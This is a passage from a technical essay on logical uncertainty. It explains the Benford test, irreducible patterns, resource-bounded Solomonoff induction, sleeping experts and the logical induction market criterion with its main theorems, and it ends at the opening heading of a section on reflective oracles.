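To state the test exactly, list all the sentences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Let $s_n$ be the position in this list of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". Choose an increasing time limit T(N) that lies between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. A program M receives N and must output a probability M(N) within a constant multiple of R(N) steps, where $R(N)=T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$. To pass, the program's answers for the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 must approach the Benford frequency as n grows:

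$$M(s_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\log_{10}2\approx 0.301$$

The time limit can be enormous, since k could be 100. But k stays fixed while n grows, so direct calculation eventually becomes hopeless.

A program could pass the test by having 0.301 written into it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalised test, which requires the program to find the right frequency in every sequence that looks random to a fast observer.

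### What looks random to a fast observer

The 0.301 answer is best only if no quick rule picks out cases where a different answer would do better. Such a rule existed for the first version of the test, in Garrabrant's 2015 series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, because it used the Ackermann numbers, n↑ⁿn. Whenever n is a power of 10, so is the n-th Ackermann number, and its first digit is therefore 1. A good forecaster should give those cases a probability of 1.

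The 2016 paper makes the idea precise with what it calls an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of positions in the list of sentences. ZFC must prove or refute every sentence in S, and some program must recognise membership of S within time T(N). Now let W be any program that selects some of the sentences in S within the same time limit, and let K(W) be its length in bits. Among the first m sentences that W selects, let r(m, W) be the share that are provable. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is one constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards that W's selection reaches,

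$$|r(m,W)-p|<\frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

If c = 1, the share of truths among the first million sentences chosen by a 100-bit selection rule may differ from p by up to 0.16. Among the first ten billion, the difference must be less than 0.002. So no short, fast rule can keep finding sentences that are true noticeably more or less often than p.

The bound takes its form from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running frequency of heads in a series of coin flips strays from its expected value. If flips of a coin with probability p of heads determined which sentences were provable, S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern. A bound that shrank any faster in m would exclude such random patterns. The bound is looser for longer rules because there are so many of them that some would fit the flips by chance.

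A program passes the generalised test if M(N) converges to p along every irreducible pattern with probability p. Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proof that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern, and note that another fast-growing sequence could replace 3↑ⁿ3. Applying the test to far digits of pi requires a similar assumption, with p = 0.1.

### Sampling programs that fit the known answers

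An obvious way to pass is to run Solomonoff induction with a time limit. Without a limit it would settle on the program that generates the true answers, which is useless to a forecaster who can't wait for that program to finish. A post from June 2015 in the same series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes the attempt. To predict bit N of a sequence:

1. Spend part of the available time calculating the first i bits, where i is much smaller than N.
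2. Draw a random program that can itself flip coins, with shorter programs more likely.
3. Run it under a time limit. If it gets any of the first i bits wrong, discard it and draw again.
4. Output its guess for bit N.

The chance that this procedure outputs a 1 serves as the forecast.

Garrabrant had good reason to expect success. Suppose a program fits the known answers but gives the Benford sentences probability 0.5. A slightly longer program could copy it everywhere else and output 1 with probability 0.301 on those sentences. This variant is more likely to get them right, and its advantage grows with every further sentence, so it should eventually outweigh the penalty for the extra length.

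The argument does not account for the fact that a program survives only if all its answers are right. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the predictor sees each bit before it predicts the next. Here, a program must guess an early bit when it has little time, and that bit may still be unknown when the procedure requests a much later one. By then the program has time to work out how the two bits are connected. Since it cannot change its earlier guess, its best chance of being right about both is to make the later guess consistent with the earlier one. A later draft, *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, calls this an incentive to "double down on past mistakes".

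The pi-digit screen from the first section shows when this matters. Let f(t) be the bit on the screen at step t, which is 1 if digit number $10^{20+t}$ of pi is a 7. On its own, the screen should cause no trouble, because its bits have no useful connections with one another. This resembles Garrabrant's weak Benford test, where the method is given the information that only the Benford sentences count. He reports that the method passes this test, though he did not write up the proof.

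*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives a construction that adds the missing connections. In the screen example, the screen still shows f at even steps. At step 2k+1, it shows a 1 if f(2k+1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and a 0 if they are equal. The right forecast is still 10 per cent at even steps, and is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, at odd steps.

Suppose the sampled programs may run for N³ steps at step N. At step 2k+1 they cannot calculate either digit, so the good ones guess 1 with probability 0.18. At step 10ᵏ, for large k, they have time to calculate f(2k+1) but not f(10ᵏ). If f(2k+1) is 0, the display must show the same bit at step 10ᵏ as at step 2k+1. A program that repeats its earlier guess is then right about both steps or wrong about both. A program that makes a new guess, choosing 1 with probability 0.1, can get the first right and the second wrong. Such losses accumulate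 over many values of k, until nearly all the surviving programs repeat their earlier guesses.

The forecast for step 10ᵏ is therefore 18 per cent when f(2k+1) is 0, and 82 per cent when f(2k+1) is 1 and the programs reverse their earlier guess. It should be 10 per cent in both cases, because a guess made in ignorance is not evidence about a digit of pi. The forecast for step 2k+1 should change instead, but the program has already made it. In Garrabrant's own version, the hard bits are 1 a third of the time, and the method alternates between 4/9 and 5/9.

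This establishes that the method fails on sequences built to contain such links, but there is only an argument, not a proof, that it fails on the full list of mathematical sentences. A commenter found a gap in the June post's first example, and Garrabrant repaired it by restricting the method to two linked families of sentences. He saw no reason to expect the method to do better on the full list, which also contains those families. That seems right, since "φ if and only if ψ" is a sentence whenever φ and ψ are.

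### An algorithm that passes

The successful algorithm looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose known truth values can serve as a guide, rather than a program that gets everything right. Given sentence number N, it tries every probability P of the form j/N. A program X of fewer than log N bits represents a possible reference class containing the sentence. Another such program, Y, represents the possible objection that some other class containing the sentence has a different frequency.

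For each pair, the algorithm goes through the sentences that belong to both classes, in order, and searches for a proof or refutation of each within time T(N). It stops at the first sentence it cannot settle. Let Q be the number settled and F the share of them that are true. The score of P is

$$B_N(X,Y,P)=\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt Q}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score that any X can achieve against each Y and takes the highest of these as P's final score. It then outputs the P with the lowest final score. For example, if P is 0.5, the observed frequency is 0.1 and Y is 100 bits long, the second term is about 2.5 after a million settled sentences and about 226 after ten billion.

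Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the generalised Benford test. Let Z be the program that recognises an irreducible pattern S with probability p. The proof has two halves:

- If P is as close to p as the grid allows, Z is a good reference class against every objection. The sentences that Z and Y have in common are a quickly selected part of S, so their frequency obeys the bound above, and the score stays below some constant C.
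- If P differs from p by at least ε, use Z as the objection. A reference class X of C bits or more already scores at least C. There are only finitely many shorter ones, and each that still contains the sentence at late stages shares infinitely many sentences with Z. The frequency among those sentences approaches p, so as Q grows the score rises above C.

For large N, the chosen P must therefore be within ε of p. The links on the altered screen do not prevent this, because the algorithm compares P only with settled truths, not with its own earlier guesses.

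The algorithm's running time is of order $T(N)\,N^4\log T(N)$, because there are about N candidate values of P, N programs for X, N for Y and up to N sentences to check, and each simulation takes up to about T(N) log T(N) steps. For sentence number 1,000, this means around $10^{12}$ simulations. The algorithm also uses more time than the selection rules that define "looks random", which run within T(N). Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm to show that the property is achievable and do not suggest using it.

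### Hypotheses that may abstain

In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm, and *Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes its main features. In this algorithm a hypothesis may decline to make a forecast. Researchers in online learning call such a hypothesis a sleeping expert. The algorithm's forecast M is the weighted average of the forecasts from the hypotheses that are awake, meaning those that make one. When the answer arrives, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each awake hypothesis h by the probability h gave to the correct answer, divided by the probability M gave to it. The weight of a sleeping hypothesis stays the same, as if it had agreed with M.

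These updates leave the total weight unchanged. If the total is 1 and h starts with weight $w_h$, its weight can never exceed 1, so

$$\prod_{i\in S_h}M_i\;\ge\;w_h\prod_{i\in S_h}h_i$$

Here $S_h$ is the set of steps at which h has made a forecast, and $M_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities that M and h gave to the correct answer at step i. This is dominance again, but it now holds separately on every subsequence that some hypothesis covers. A hypothesis about digits of pi need not forecast anything else, so its success no longer depends on guesses about unrelated questions. Chiang and Wyeth's *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior* shows that Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle can use sleeping experts too.

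*Bounded Solomonoff Induction* explains that the algorithm's guarantee holds only when the forecaster has time to calculate every earlier answer before making the next forecast, a requirement the post calls unrealistic. Mathematical questions often stay open while harder ones arrive, and some never get an answer. The earlier algorithm is ugly, but it handles both situations.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows why late answers are a problem. Suppose forecasters must predict one coin flip once, a second flip 10 times, a third 100 times and a fourth 1,000 times, always before seeing that flip. Under squared error, a forecaster who says 0.5 each time loses about 278 points over the 1,111 predictions. A gambler who always says "heads" loses at most 111 if the fourth flip is heads, and at least 1,000 if it is tails. If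 the runs keep getting longer in this way, the gambler's total loss keeps switching between lower and higher than the forecaster's, so comparing total losses never identifies the better forecaster.

Their solution compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions in which each was made after the answer to the previous one was known. If some forecaster in the pool makes the best possible forecasts, the solution's forecasts converge to them. But the comparisons can be extremely rare, and they call their bounds on the speed of convergence very weak. The theorem also assumes that the environment is really random. Extending it to fixed mathematical facts requires a definition of randomness relative to observers with limited time, which they leave open.

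### The missing coherent limit

None of these methods is guaranteed to be coherent. A program could pass the generalised Benford test and still give φ and not-φ probabilities that do not add up to 1. If ψ is provable, then so are not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. These sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the Benford algorithm's answers along the sequence converge to 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) leaves open whether the answers converge when ψ is undecidable, and whether any program both passes the generalised test and converges to a coherent assignment of probabilities.

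Part of the difficulty is the rule of stopping at the first unsettled sentence. The rule guards against bias, because if true sentences in some class have shorter proofs than false ones have refutations, the sentences settled so far will include too many true ones. But under this rule, a single undecidable sentence blocks all the evidence after it. In *Benford Test with Gaps*, from December 2015, Garrabrant proposed a stronger test that mixes in undecidable sentences. If a third of the sentences are provable, a third refutable and a third undecidable, and there is no quick way to tell which are which, the forecasts should end up between 1/3 and 2/3.

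Garrabrant shows that forecasts cannot always converge to the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences, which is 1/2 here, though it may seem natural to demand this. Suppose we replace the n-th undecidable sentence u with "u, or the forecaster gives a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If the forecaster goes below 3/5 only finitely often, all but finitely many of these sentences stay undecidable, so its forecasts should converge to 1/2, which would put them below 3/5 infinitely often. If it goes below 3/5 infinitely often, all of these sentences become provable. Two thirds of the whole sequence is then true, so the forecasts should converge to 2/3, which is impossible if they fall below 3/5 infinitely often.

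Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductive coherence guarantees a coherent limit. Its conditions apply to sequences of sentences that a program can generate quickly, and they also cover each single sentence because a program can repeat one sentence forever. It also implies that if a program quickly lists sentences that all exclude one another, their probabilities must fall towards 0. In early 2016 it was still unclear how to combine inductive coherence with the Benford property.

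In January 2016, Garrabrant worked out how to pass a stronger version of the Benford test. In February, he noticed that a single condition on betting implies both the Benford property and a coherent limit. That condition became the basis of *Logical Induction* (2016).

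## Logical induction

Garrabrant's condition treats probabilities as prices. If a forecaster gives a sentence a probability of 0.80, anyone may buy or sell a share at $0.80, and the share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader who notices a pattern in the forecaster's errors can therefore profit at the forecaster's expense. *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant wrote with four colleagues, requires that no fast trading program can make unlimited money from the forecaster's prices while risking only a limited amount.

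### The market and its traders

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on each day n, and each set contains the previous one. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The market is another program that assigns a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 to every sentence φ on every day.

Each day, a trader submits a strategy containing a formula for each sentence it trades. The formula turns market prices, including that day's, into a number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling, and a trader may sell shares it does not own. The formulas use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maxima and a safe form of division, 1/max(1, x). These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes a trade jump. A trader is efficient if a program can output its strategy for day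 n in time polynomial in n. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), notes that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial.

A trader can profit without understanding the sentences. Suppose φ costs $0.55 and not-not-φ costs $0.60. The trader can buy shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of not-not-φ, choosing a number proportional to the price difference. The two shares always pay the same amount, so the trader keeps the difference.

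Many shares wait a long time for a verdict, and some never get one, so the definition needs a way to value them in the meantime. A world W assigns true (1) or false (0) to every sentence and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. If $T_i(\varphi)$ is the number of shares of φ the trader bought on day i, its holdings on day n are worth, in the world W,

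$$V_n(W)=\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\big)$$

A trader exploits a market if the net value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

This way of valuing holdings lets traders profit even from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible world, where the trader has lost $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least ten shares pay out in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

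### Selling overpriced sevens

In the pi-digit screen example, let $s_n$ be the sentence "digit number $10^{20+n}$ of pi is a 7". Suppose the market prices $s_n$ at $0.80 on each day n, and a trader sells one share a day. About one share in ten pays out $1, so after 100 days the trader has collected $80 and owes about $10, for a profit of about $70. After 1,000 days the profit is about $700.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the answers arrive promptly. Until the deductive process settles a digit, that digit is a 7 in some plausible world, and in that world the sale loses $0.20. A trader with 1,000 unsettled sales could be down $200. If the number of unsettled sales grows without limit, so do the trader's possible losses, and so the trader does not exploit the market under the definition.

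A more patient trader does exploit the market. It sells one share, spends a little time each day checking whether the deductive process has settled that digit, and sells again only when it has, so it never has more than $0.20 at risk on unsettled digits. An unlucky run of 7s at the start costs it a finite amount, which later sales recover. It gains $0.70 per sale on average and never stops selling, so its gains have no upper bound. The waits between sales become enormous, but the definition of exploitation doesn't limit how long a trader can take.

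The same reasoning applies to smaller errors. If the price keeps returning to $0.12, a trader that sells only at about that price gains two cents a sale. If it keeps returning to $0.08, a buyer gains two cents. In a logical inductor, the price of $s_n$ on day n must therefore converge to $0.10. The price of any single claim about a digit instead goes to 0 or 1 after the calculation finishes.

The argument needs about one in ten of the shares that this particular trader sells to pay out, and the trader chooses its moments by looking at prices. The theorem therefore has a condition. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time and that PA proves or refutes one by one. Let $t_i$ be 1 if PA proves $\varphi_i$ and 0 if PA refutes it. A weighting gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. It may depend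 on market prices in the same continuous way as a trade, and an efficient program must be able to write it down. If, for every such weighting,

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}\;\longrightarrow\;p$$

then $P_n(\varphi_n)$ converges to p. This is the counterpart of the generalised Benford test. For late digits of pi, it remains an assumption that every weighting gives one tenth.

### Building the prices

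*Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. Each day it does the following:

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial. On day n, trader k runs its program for as many steps as its polynomial allows and submits the strategy the program has printed, or makes no trade if there is none. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list. Trader k joins the market on day k.
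2. **Cap the losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose b is 5 and the copy is already $3 down in some plausible world. If today's trade could lose another $4 there, the copy makes only half the trade.
3. **Combine the copies.** Multiply the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by $2^{-k-b}$, and add everything up. The combined trader can lose at most $\sum_k\sum_b b\,2^{-k-b}=2$ dollars.
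4. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the combined trader's trades today gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, in total, which limits the gains of every trader in the mixture. For example, trader 10's copy with a budget of $5 has a weight of $2^{-15}$, or 1/32,768. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so this copy's weighted gain is at most $3, and its own gain is at most 3 × 32,768 = $98,304. Any trader with bounded losses has a copy whose budget never restricts its trades, and that copy's gains have a similar limit. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

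The limits can be very high. If trader 10 were the patient seller of sevens, it could make about 140,000 sales at $0.80 before reaching its limit. For trader 1,000, the limit is above $10^{300}$ dollars.

### Continuity and Brouwer's theorem

In the last step, the trades depend on today's prices, and the algorithm sets those prices in response to the trades. Despite this apparent circularity, a solution exists because the trades vary continuously with the prices.

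Suppose there is only one sentence, and at price p trader 1 buys 0.1 − p shares and trader 2 buys 0.5 − p. As long as no budget cap takes effect, the weights of trader 1's copies add up to 1/2 and those of trader 2's copies to 1/4. The combined trader then buys 0.175 − 0.75p shares. This is zero when p is about 0.23, where trader 2's copies buy exactly what trader 1's copies sell. If sentences of this kind are true one time in ten, trader 2 loses money on average. Its copies reach their budget caps, and the price moves towards 0.1.

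When the market prices only one sentence, the amount the combined trader buys or sells changes continuously with the price, so if it buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price at which it does neither. If it buys at every price, the market can set the price at $1, where buying never makes a profit, and if it sells at every price, the market can set the price at $0.

With several sentences, a trade in one may depend on the prices of the others, so we cannot find the prices one at a time. If the strategies mention m sentences, a list of prices V is a point in an m-dimensional cube. The proof adjusts every price at once by adding to it the number of shares the combined trader T would buy, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1:

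$$V(\varphi)\;\mapsto\;\max\big(0,\min\big(1,\;V(\varphi)+T(V)(\varphi)\big)\big)$$

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At a point that the adjustment leaves unmoved, the combined trader buys a sentence only at exactly $1, sells it only at exactly $0, and otherwise does not trade it, so it cannot profit whichever sentences are true.

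The prices at the fixed point may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out in full. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one that meets the $2^{-n}$ limit for all $2^m$ ways of assigning true and false to the m sentences. By continuity, such a list exists close to the fixed point.

Without continuity, a trader may be able to profit at every price the market could set. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below $0.50", and suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below $0.50 and sells one otherwise. The trader always profits, because any price below $0.50 makes χ true and any other price makes it false. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, so the market can choose that price. In effect, continuity means that traders see prices only to a finite precision.

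### Coherence and provable patterns

*Logical Induction* derives its other results from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor. The first is that the price $P_n(\varphi)$ of every sentence φ converges to a limit $P_\infty(\varphi)$, and that these limits are coherent.

Suppose the price of φ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least $0.20 each time without owning more than one share. It would not need to predict when the price would rise or fall. The criterion rules this out, so the price must converge.

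To see why the limits must be coherent, suppose PA proves that φ and ψ can't both be true, but the limits are 0.30 for φ, 0.40 for ψ and 0.60 for "φ or ψ". Once the prices are close to these limits and the deductive process has ruled out φ and ψ both being true, a trader can buy "φ or ψ" for $0.60 and sell the other two for $0.70. The shares cancel out in every plausible world, which leaves a profit of about $0.10 a day. The trader must not start before it is safe, but nobody needs to calculate that day, because the list of traders contains a version for every possible starting day.

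Each day's prices are computable, so they cannot be fully coherent, by an impossibility result that Mercier and colleagues, among others, have proved. The limit of these prices is coherent but not computable.

Logical induction gives probabilities with a coherent limit, as does Demski's prior. Inductive coherence also includes a stronger condition on timing, which requires that $P_n(\varphi_n)$, the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n, converge to 1 whenever φ₁, φ₂, … are theorems that a program can list in polynomial time. Suppose this price were below 0.95 infinitely often. A trader could buy one such share, wait for the deductive process to reach the proof, collect at least $0.05 in profit and buy the next. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, even if the proofs took longer and longer to arrive.

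For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. A logical inductor's probability for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" gets close to 1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run. Its probabilities for the three outputs also eventually add up to about 1, even if nothing indicates which is right. A more general theorem covers any linear relationship between truth values that an efficient program can list. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven probabilities eventually add up to about 3.

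Logical inductors therefore have both inductive coherence and the Benford property.

However, logical inductors do not necessarily become certain of a general law by learning its instances. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to 1. But the price of "PA is consistent", which PA neither proves nor disproves, converges to something strictly between 0 and 1. Sawin and Demski's result on sentences with two quantifiers shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a computable method. *Logical Induction* drops the requirement that instances should eventually make a law certain.

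### Calibration and its conditions

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the sentences it prices at $0.80 are true. Logical inductors have this property only under conditions. As before, take a sequence of sentences that PA proves or refutes one by one, and any weighting of the kind described above. The average error

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(P_i(\varphi_i)-t_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}$$

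comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again as n grows, and if it converges, it converges to 0. To get calibration, choose weights that pick out the days when the price is between 0.79 and 0.81, fading in and out at the edges so that they stay continuous. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a value in that range.

A forecaster could game a test of calibration alone by pricing some obvious truths at $0.80 to offset falsehoods at the same price. The theorem rules this out because another weighting can select the obvious truths.

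If the share of true sentences never converges, prices can look badly calibrated for long periods. For example, the runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 predictions from the previous section could each depend on the parity of a very late digit of pi instead of a coin flip, with the price always at $0.50. If the fourth digit has the stated parity, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90 per cent. If it does not, at most 111 are true, or 10 per cent. The share keeps swinging as the runs get longer, although $0.50 was a sensible price throughout.

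Two further theorems deal with this. In the first, if a weighting picks sentences so far apart that a program has time to settle each one before the next comes up, the average error converges to 0 without any assumption about frequencies. The second is a version of the theorem about random-looking sequences that uses only weightings spread thinly enough over time. Under this version, the price of the repeated parity claims does converge to $0.50 if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

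### Prices for claims about prices

The market is a program, so the language of arithmetic can express claims about the market's prices. For example, let $\psi_n$ be the claim that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the price of $\varphi_n$ is inside this range by more than a small margin $\delta_n$, the price of $\psi_n$ on the same day is above 1 − $\varepsilon_n$. If the price of $\varphi_n$ is outside the range by more than $\delta_n$, the price of $\psi_n$ is below $\varepsilon_n$. Both $\delta_n$ and $\varepsilon_n$ shrink to 0 as n grows.

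The margins matter for paradoxical sentences, such as a sentence $\chi_n$ that is equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day n is below 0.8". The price of $\chi_n$ on day n converges to 0.8, because traders would buy if it stayed clearly below 0.8, making $\chi_n$ true, and sell if it stayed clearly above, making $\chi_n$ false. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. By the result on average errors, the share of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

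Claims about future prices need a notion of expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, *Logical Induction* defines the market's expectation on day n as

$$\mathbf{E}_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}P_n\big(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}\big)$$

If f(n) is a day later than n that is not too hard to calculate, then the difference between $P_n(\varphi_n)$ and $\mathbf{E}_n(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n))$ converges to 0 as n grows. So the market price of $\varphi_n$ on day n cannot stay at \$0.60 while its expected price on day f(n) stays at \$0.90.

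A further theorem, called self-trust, concerns what the market would conclude from learning its own future price. Let $I_n$ be 0 if the price of $\varphi_n$ on day f(n) is at most $p_n$, and 1 if it is above $p_n+\delta_n$, with a straight ramp in between. Let $1(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\mathbf{E}_n\big(1(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big)\;\ge\;p_n\,\mathbf{E}_n(I_n)-\text{an error that tends to }0$$

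Roughly, the market's current probability for the sentence, conditional on the later price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence seems unlikely now.

The ramp is necessary because the theorem would fail with a sharp threshold. A counterexample is a sentence equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 0.5", which is certainly false given that its later price will be 0.5 or more. With the ramp, the market relies on its later prices except where that would require unlimited precision about them.

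### Dominance over Solomonoff's predictor

Logical inductors can also predict observations. Add new symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, one for each future bit, with no axioms about them. For a string x, let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence stating that the bits begin with x. There is a constant C > 0 such that

$$P_\infty(x)\;\ge\;C\,M(x)\quad\text{for every string }x$$

where M is Solomonoff's universal mixture. No constant makes the reverse inequality true, so the dominance is strict.

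Both halves build on non-dogmatism, the result that $P_\infty(\varphi)$ is above 0 if PA does not refute φ. If it were 0, a trader could buy one share of φ when the price fell below $0.50, another when it fell below $0.25, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would own more and more shares of a sentence that is true in some plausible world. For dominance, the traders compare the prices of strings with rising estimates of M and buy the strings that are far too cheap. If $P_\infty$ did not dominate M, then for every k such a trader could turn $1 into holdings whose average payout, weighted by M, was at least k + 1 dollars. Some sequence of bits must pay at least the average, and that sequence is plausible because PA does not constrain the new symbols.

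The dominance is strict because $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to a set of infinite bit sequences to which M gives probability zero. With all programs numbered, a sequence is in this set if bit i matches the output of program i whenever that output is 0 or 1. If program i does anything else, bit i can be either. A computer can list these requirements as programs halt, and they are consistent, so a stronger form of non-dogmatism guarantees that $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to all of them together. If M also gave the set positive probability, one could estimate M from below and use a majority vote among the strings to compute a sequence in the set. No computable sequence is in the set, because some program looks up its own bit in the sequence and outputs the opposite.

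Dominance gives $P_\infty$ a version of Solomonoff's error bound. For a computable environment μ, the total expected squared error is at most $\tfrac12\big(K(\mu)\ln2+\ln(1/C)\big)$, up to an additive constant. But this bound applies to the limiting prices, which are logically omniscient and uncomputable. If $P_\infty$ predicted the pi-digit screen, it would eventually give the correct next bit a probability close to 1, as M does. The sensible price of about $0.10 comes from the market on a particular day. Combining the two results therefore does not give a computable predictor that has Solomonoff's guarantee and also handles unfinished calculations well.

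### Dutch books and defensive forecasting

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that an incoherent bettor will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Logical induction uses a version of this argument that addresses Hacking's objection about what the bookmaker knows. The bookmaker must be an efficient program, and its winnings count only when the deductive process has confirmed enough of the logic.

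The criterion also allows finite losses. On its first day, the algorithm prices almost every sentence at $0, so an outsider could buy both φ and not-φ for nothing and be certain of a dollar. Only a scheme that could keep winning without limit would violate the criterion.

The algorithm's method of setting prices resembles defensive forecasting, a method for ordinary prediction that Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published in 2005. The forecaster first learns the opponent's betting strategy, which must be continuous, and then announces a probability at which the strategy gains nothing. If poor calibration would make the opponent rich, the forecasts must be calibrated. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster's 2004 work on deterministic calibration also uses tests that vary continuously with the forecast. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites that work alongside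 *Logical Induction*.

In the simplest form of defensive forecasting, each outcome arrives before the next forecast. A logical inductor, however, has to assign probabilities to a growing list of related sentences, which may be proved or disproved much later or never. This is why it needs Brouwer's theorem and the valuation by plausible worlds.

*Market Logic I* describes a related market with a stricter rule for short sales. A trader that owes g shares must keep at least g dollars in cash, enough to pay if the price rises to $1. If a trader sells short one share each of φ and ψ, which the deductive process has shown to be mutually exclusive, it must hold $2 under this rule. In the logical induction algorithm, the worst plausible payout is $1. The simpler rule can be applied without computing which worlds are plausible, but it makes traders hold cash that they could otherwise use to correct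 other prices.

### Cost, speed and action

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It finds prices by trial and error, and must check each candidate list of prices against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences. For 300 sentences, there are about $10^{90}$ such assignments. *Logical Induction* argues that the algorithm should be compared with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but which still helps researchers think about methods that combine many predictors. The same construction also works with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, but its guarantees are then weaker. A practical version might use such traders in a narrow domain and find approximate prices by gradient descent, though the paper leaves open whether this would work well.

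The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore implies nothing about the price on any particular day.

A better algorithm cannot supply a general deadline either. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching at once for a proof of φ and for an ε whose deadline has passed with the price still at or below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second succeeds. No program can decide theoremhood for PA, so no such function exists.

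Mercier and colleagues object that limit computability comes with no rate of convergence, and this therefore applies to logical inductors too. The caps on traders' profits give the algorithm some finite bounds, but the figure of $98,304 for a trader near the top of the list suggests that these are loose. The criterion convincingly describes where good reasoning should lead, but it gives little help in judging how far to trust the current price.

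Logical induction does not explain how to act or what to think about next. A logical inductor cannot direct its effort towards a particular conjecture that matters for a decision. *Logical Induction* suggests that a separate decision-making program could consult one to find out which mathematical facts are probably related, but calls this idea speculative. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to a problem facing agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent can only sort statements into those it has proved within its time limit and those it hasn't, whereas a logical inductor's prices would let it distinguish likely statements from unlikely ones.

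Choosing an action often involves asking what would follow from a statement that turns out to be false. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, mathematicians could sensibly say what its failure would imply, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. For such questions, a logical inductor has a conditional price of φ given ψ, which is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If ψ is consistent with PA, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for PA with ψ added as an axiom, so all the theorems about logical inductors apply to them. If PA refutes ψ, the price of ψ goes to 0 and no theorem constrains the ratio. The early conditional prices may still be reasonable, because the market has to allow for ψ until the refutation arrives, but nobody has proved that they are.

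## Reflective oracles

Solomonoff induction assumes that the predictor is logically omniscient and that it is outside the world it predicts. Logical induction drops the first assumption, and reflective oracles address the second. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can consult about the output of other programs, including programs that consult the same device. Using one still assumes logical omniscience, because if a program prints a very late digit of pi, the device immediately gives correct information about that digit.

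### Why a halting oracle is not enough

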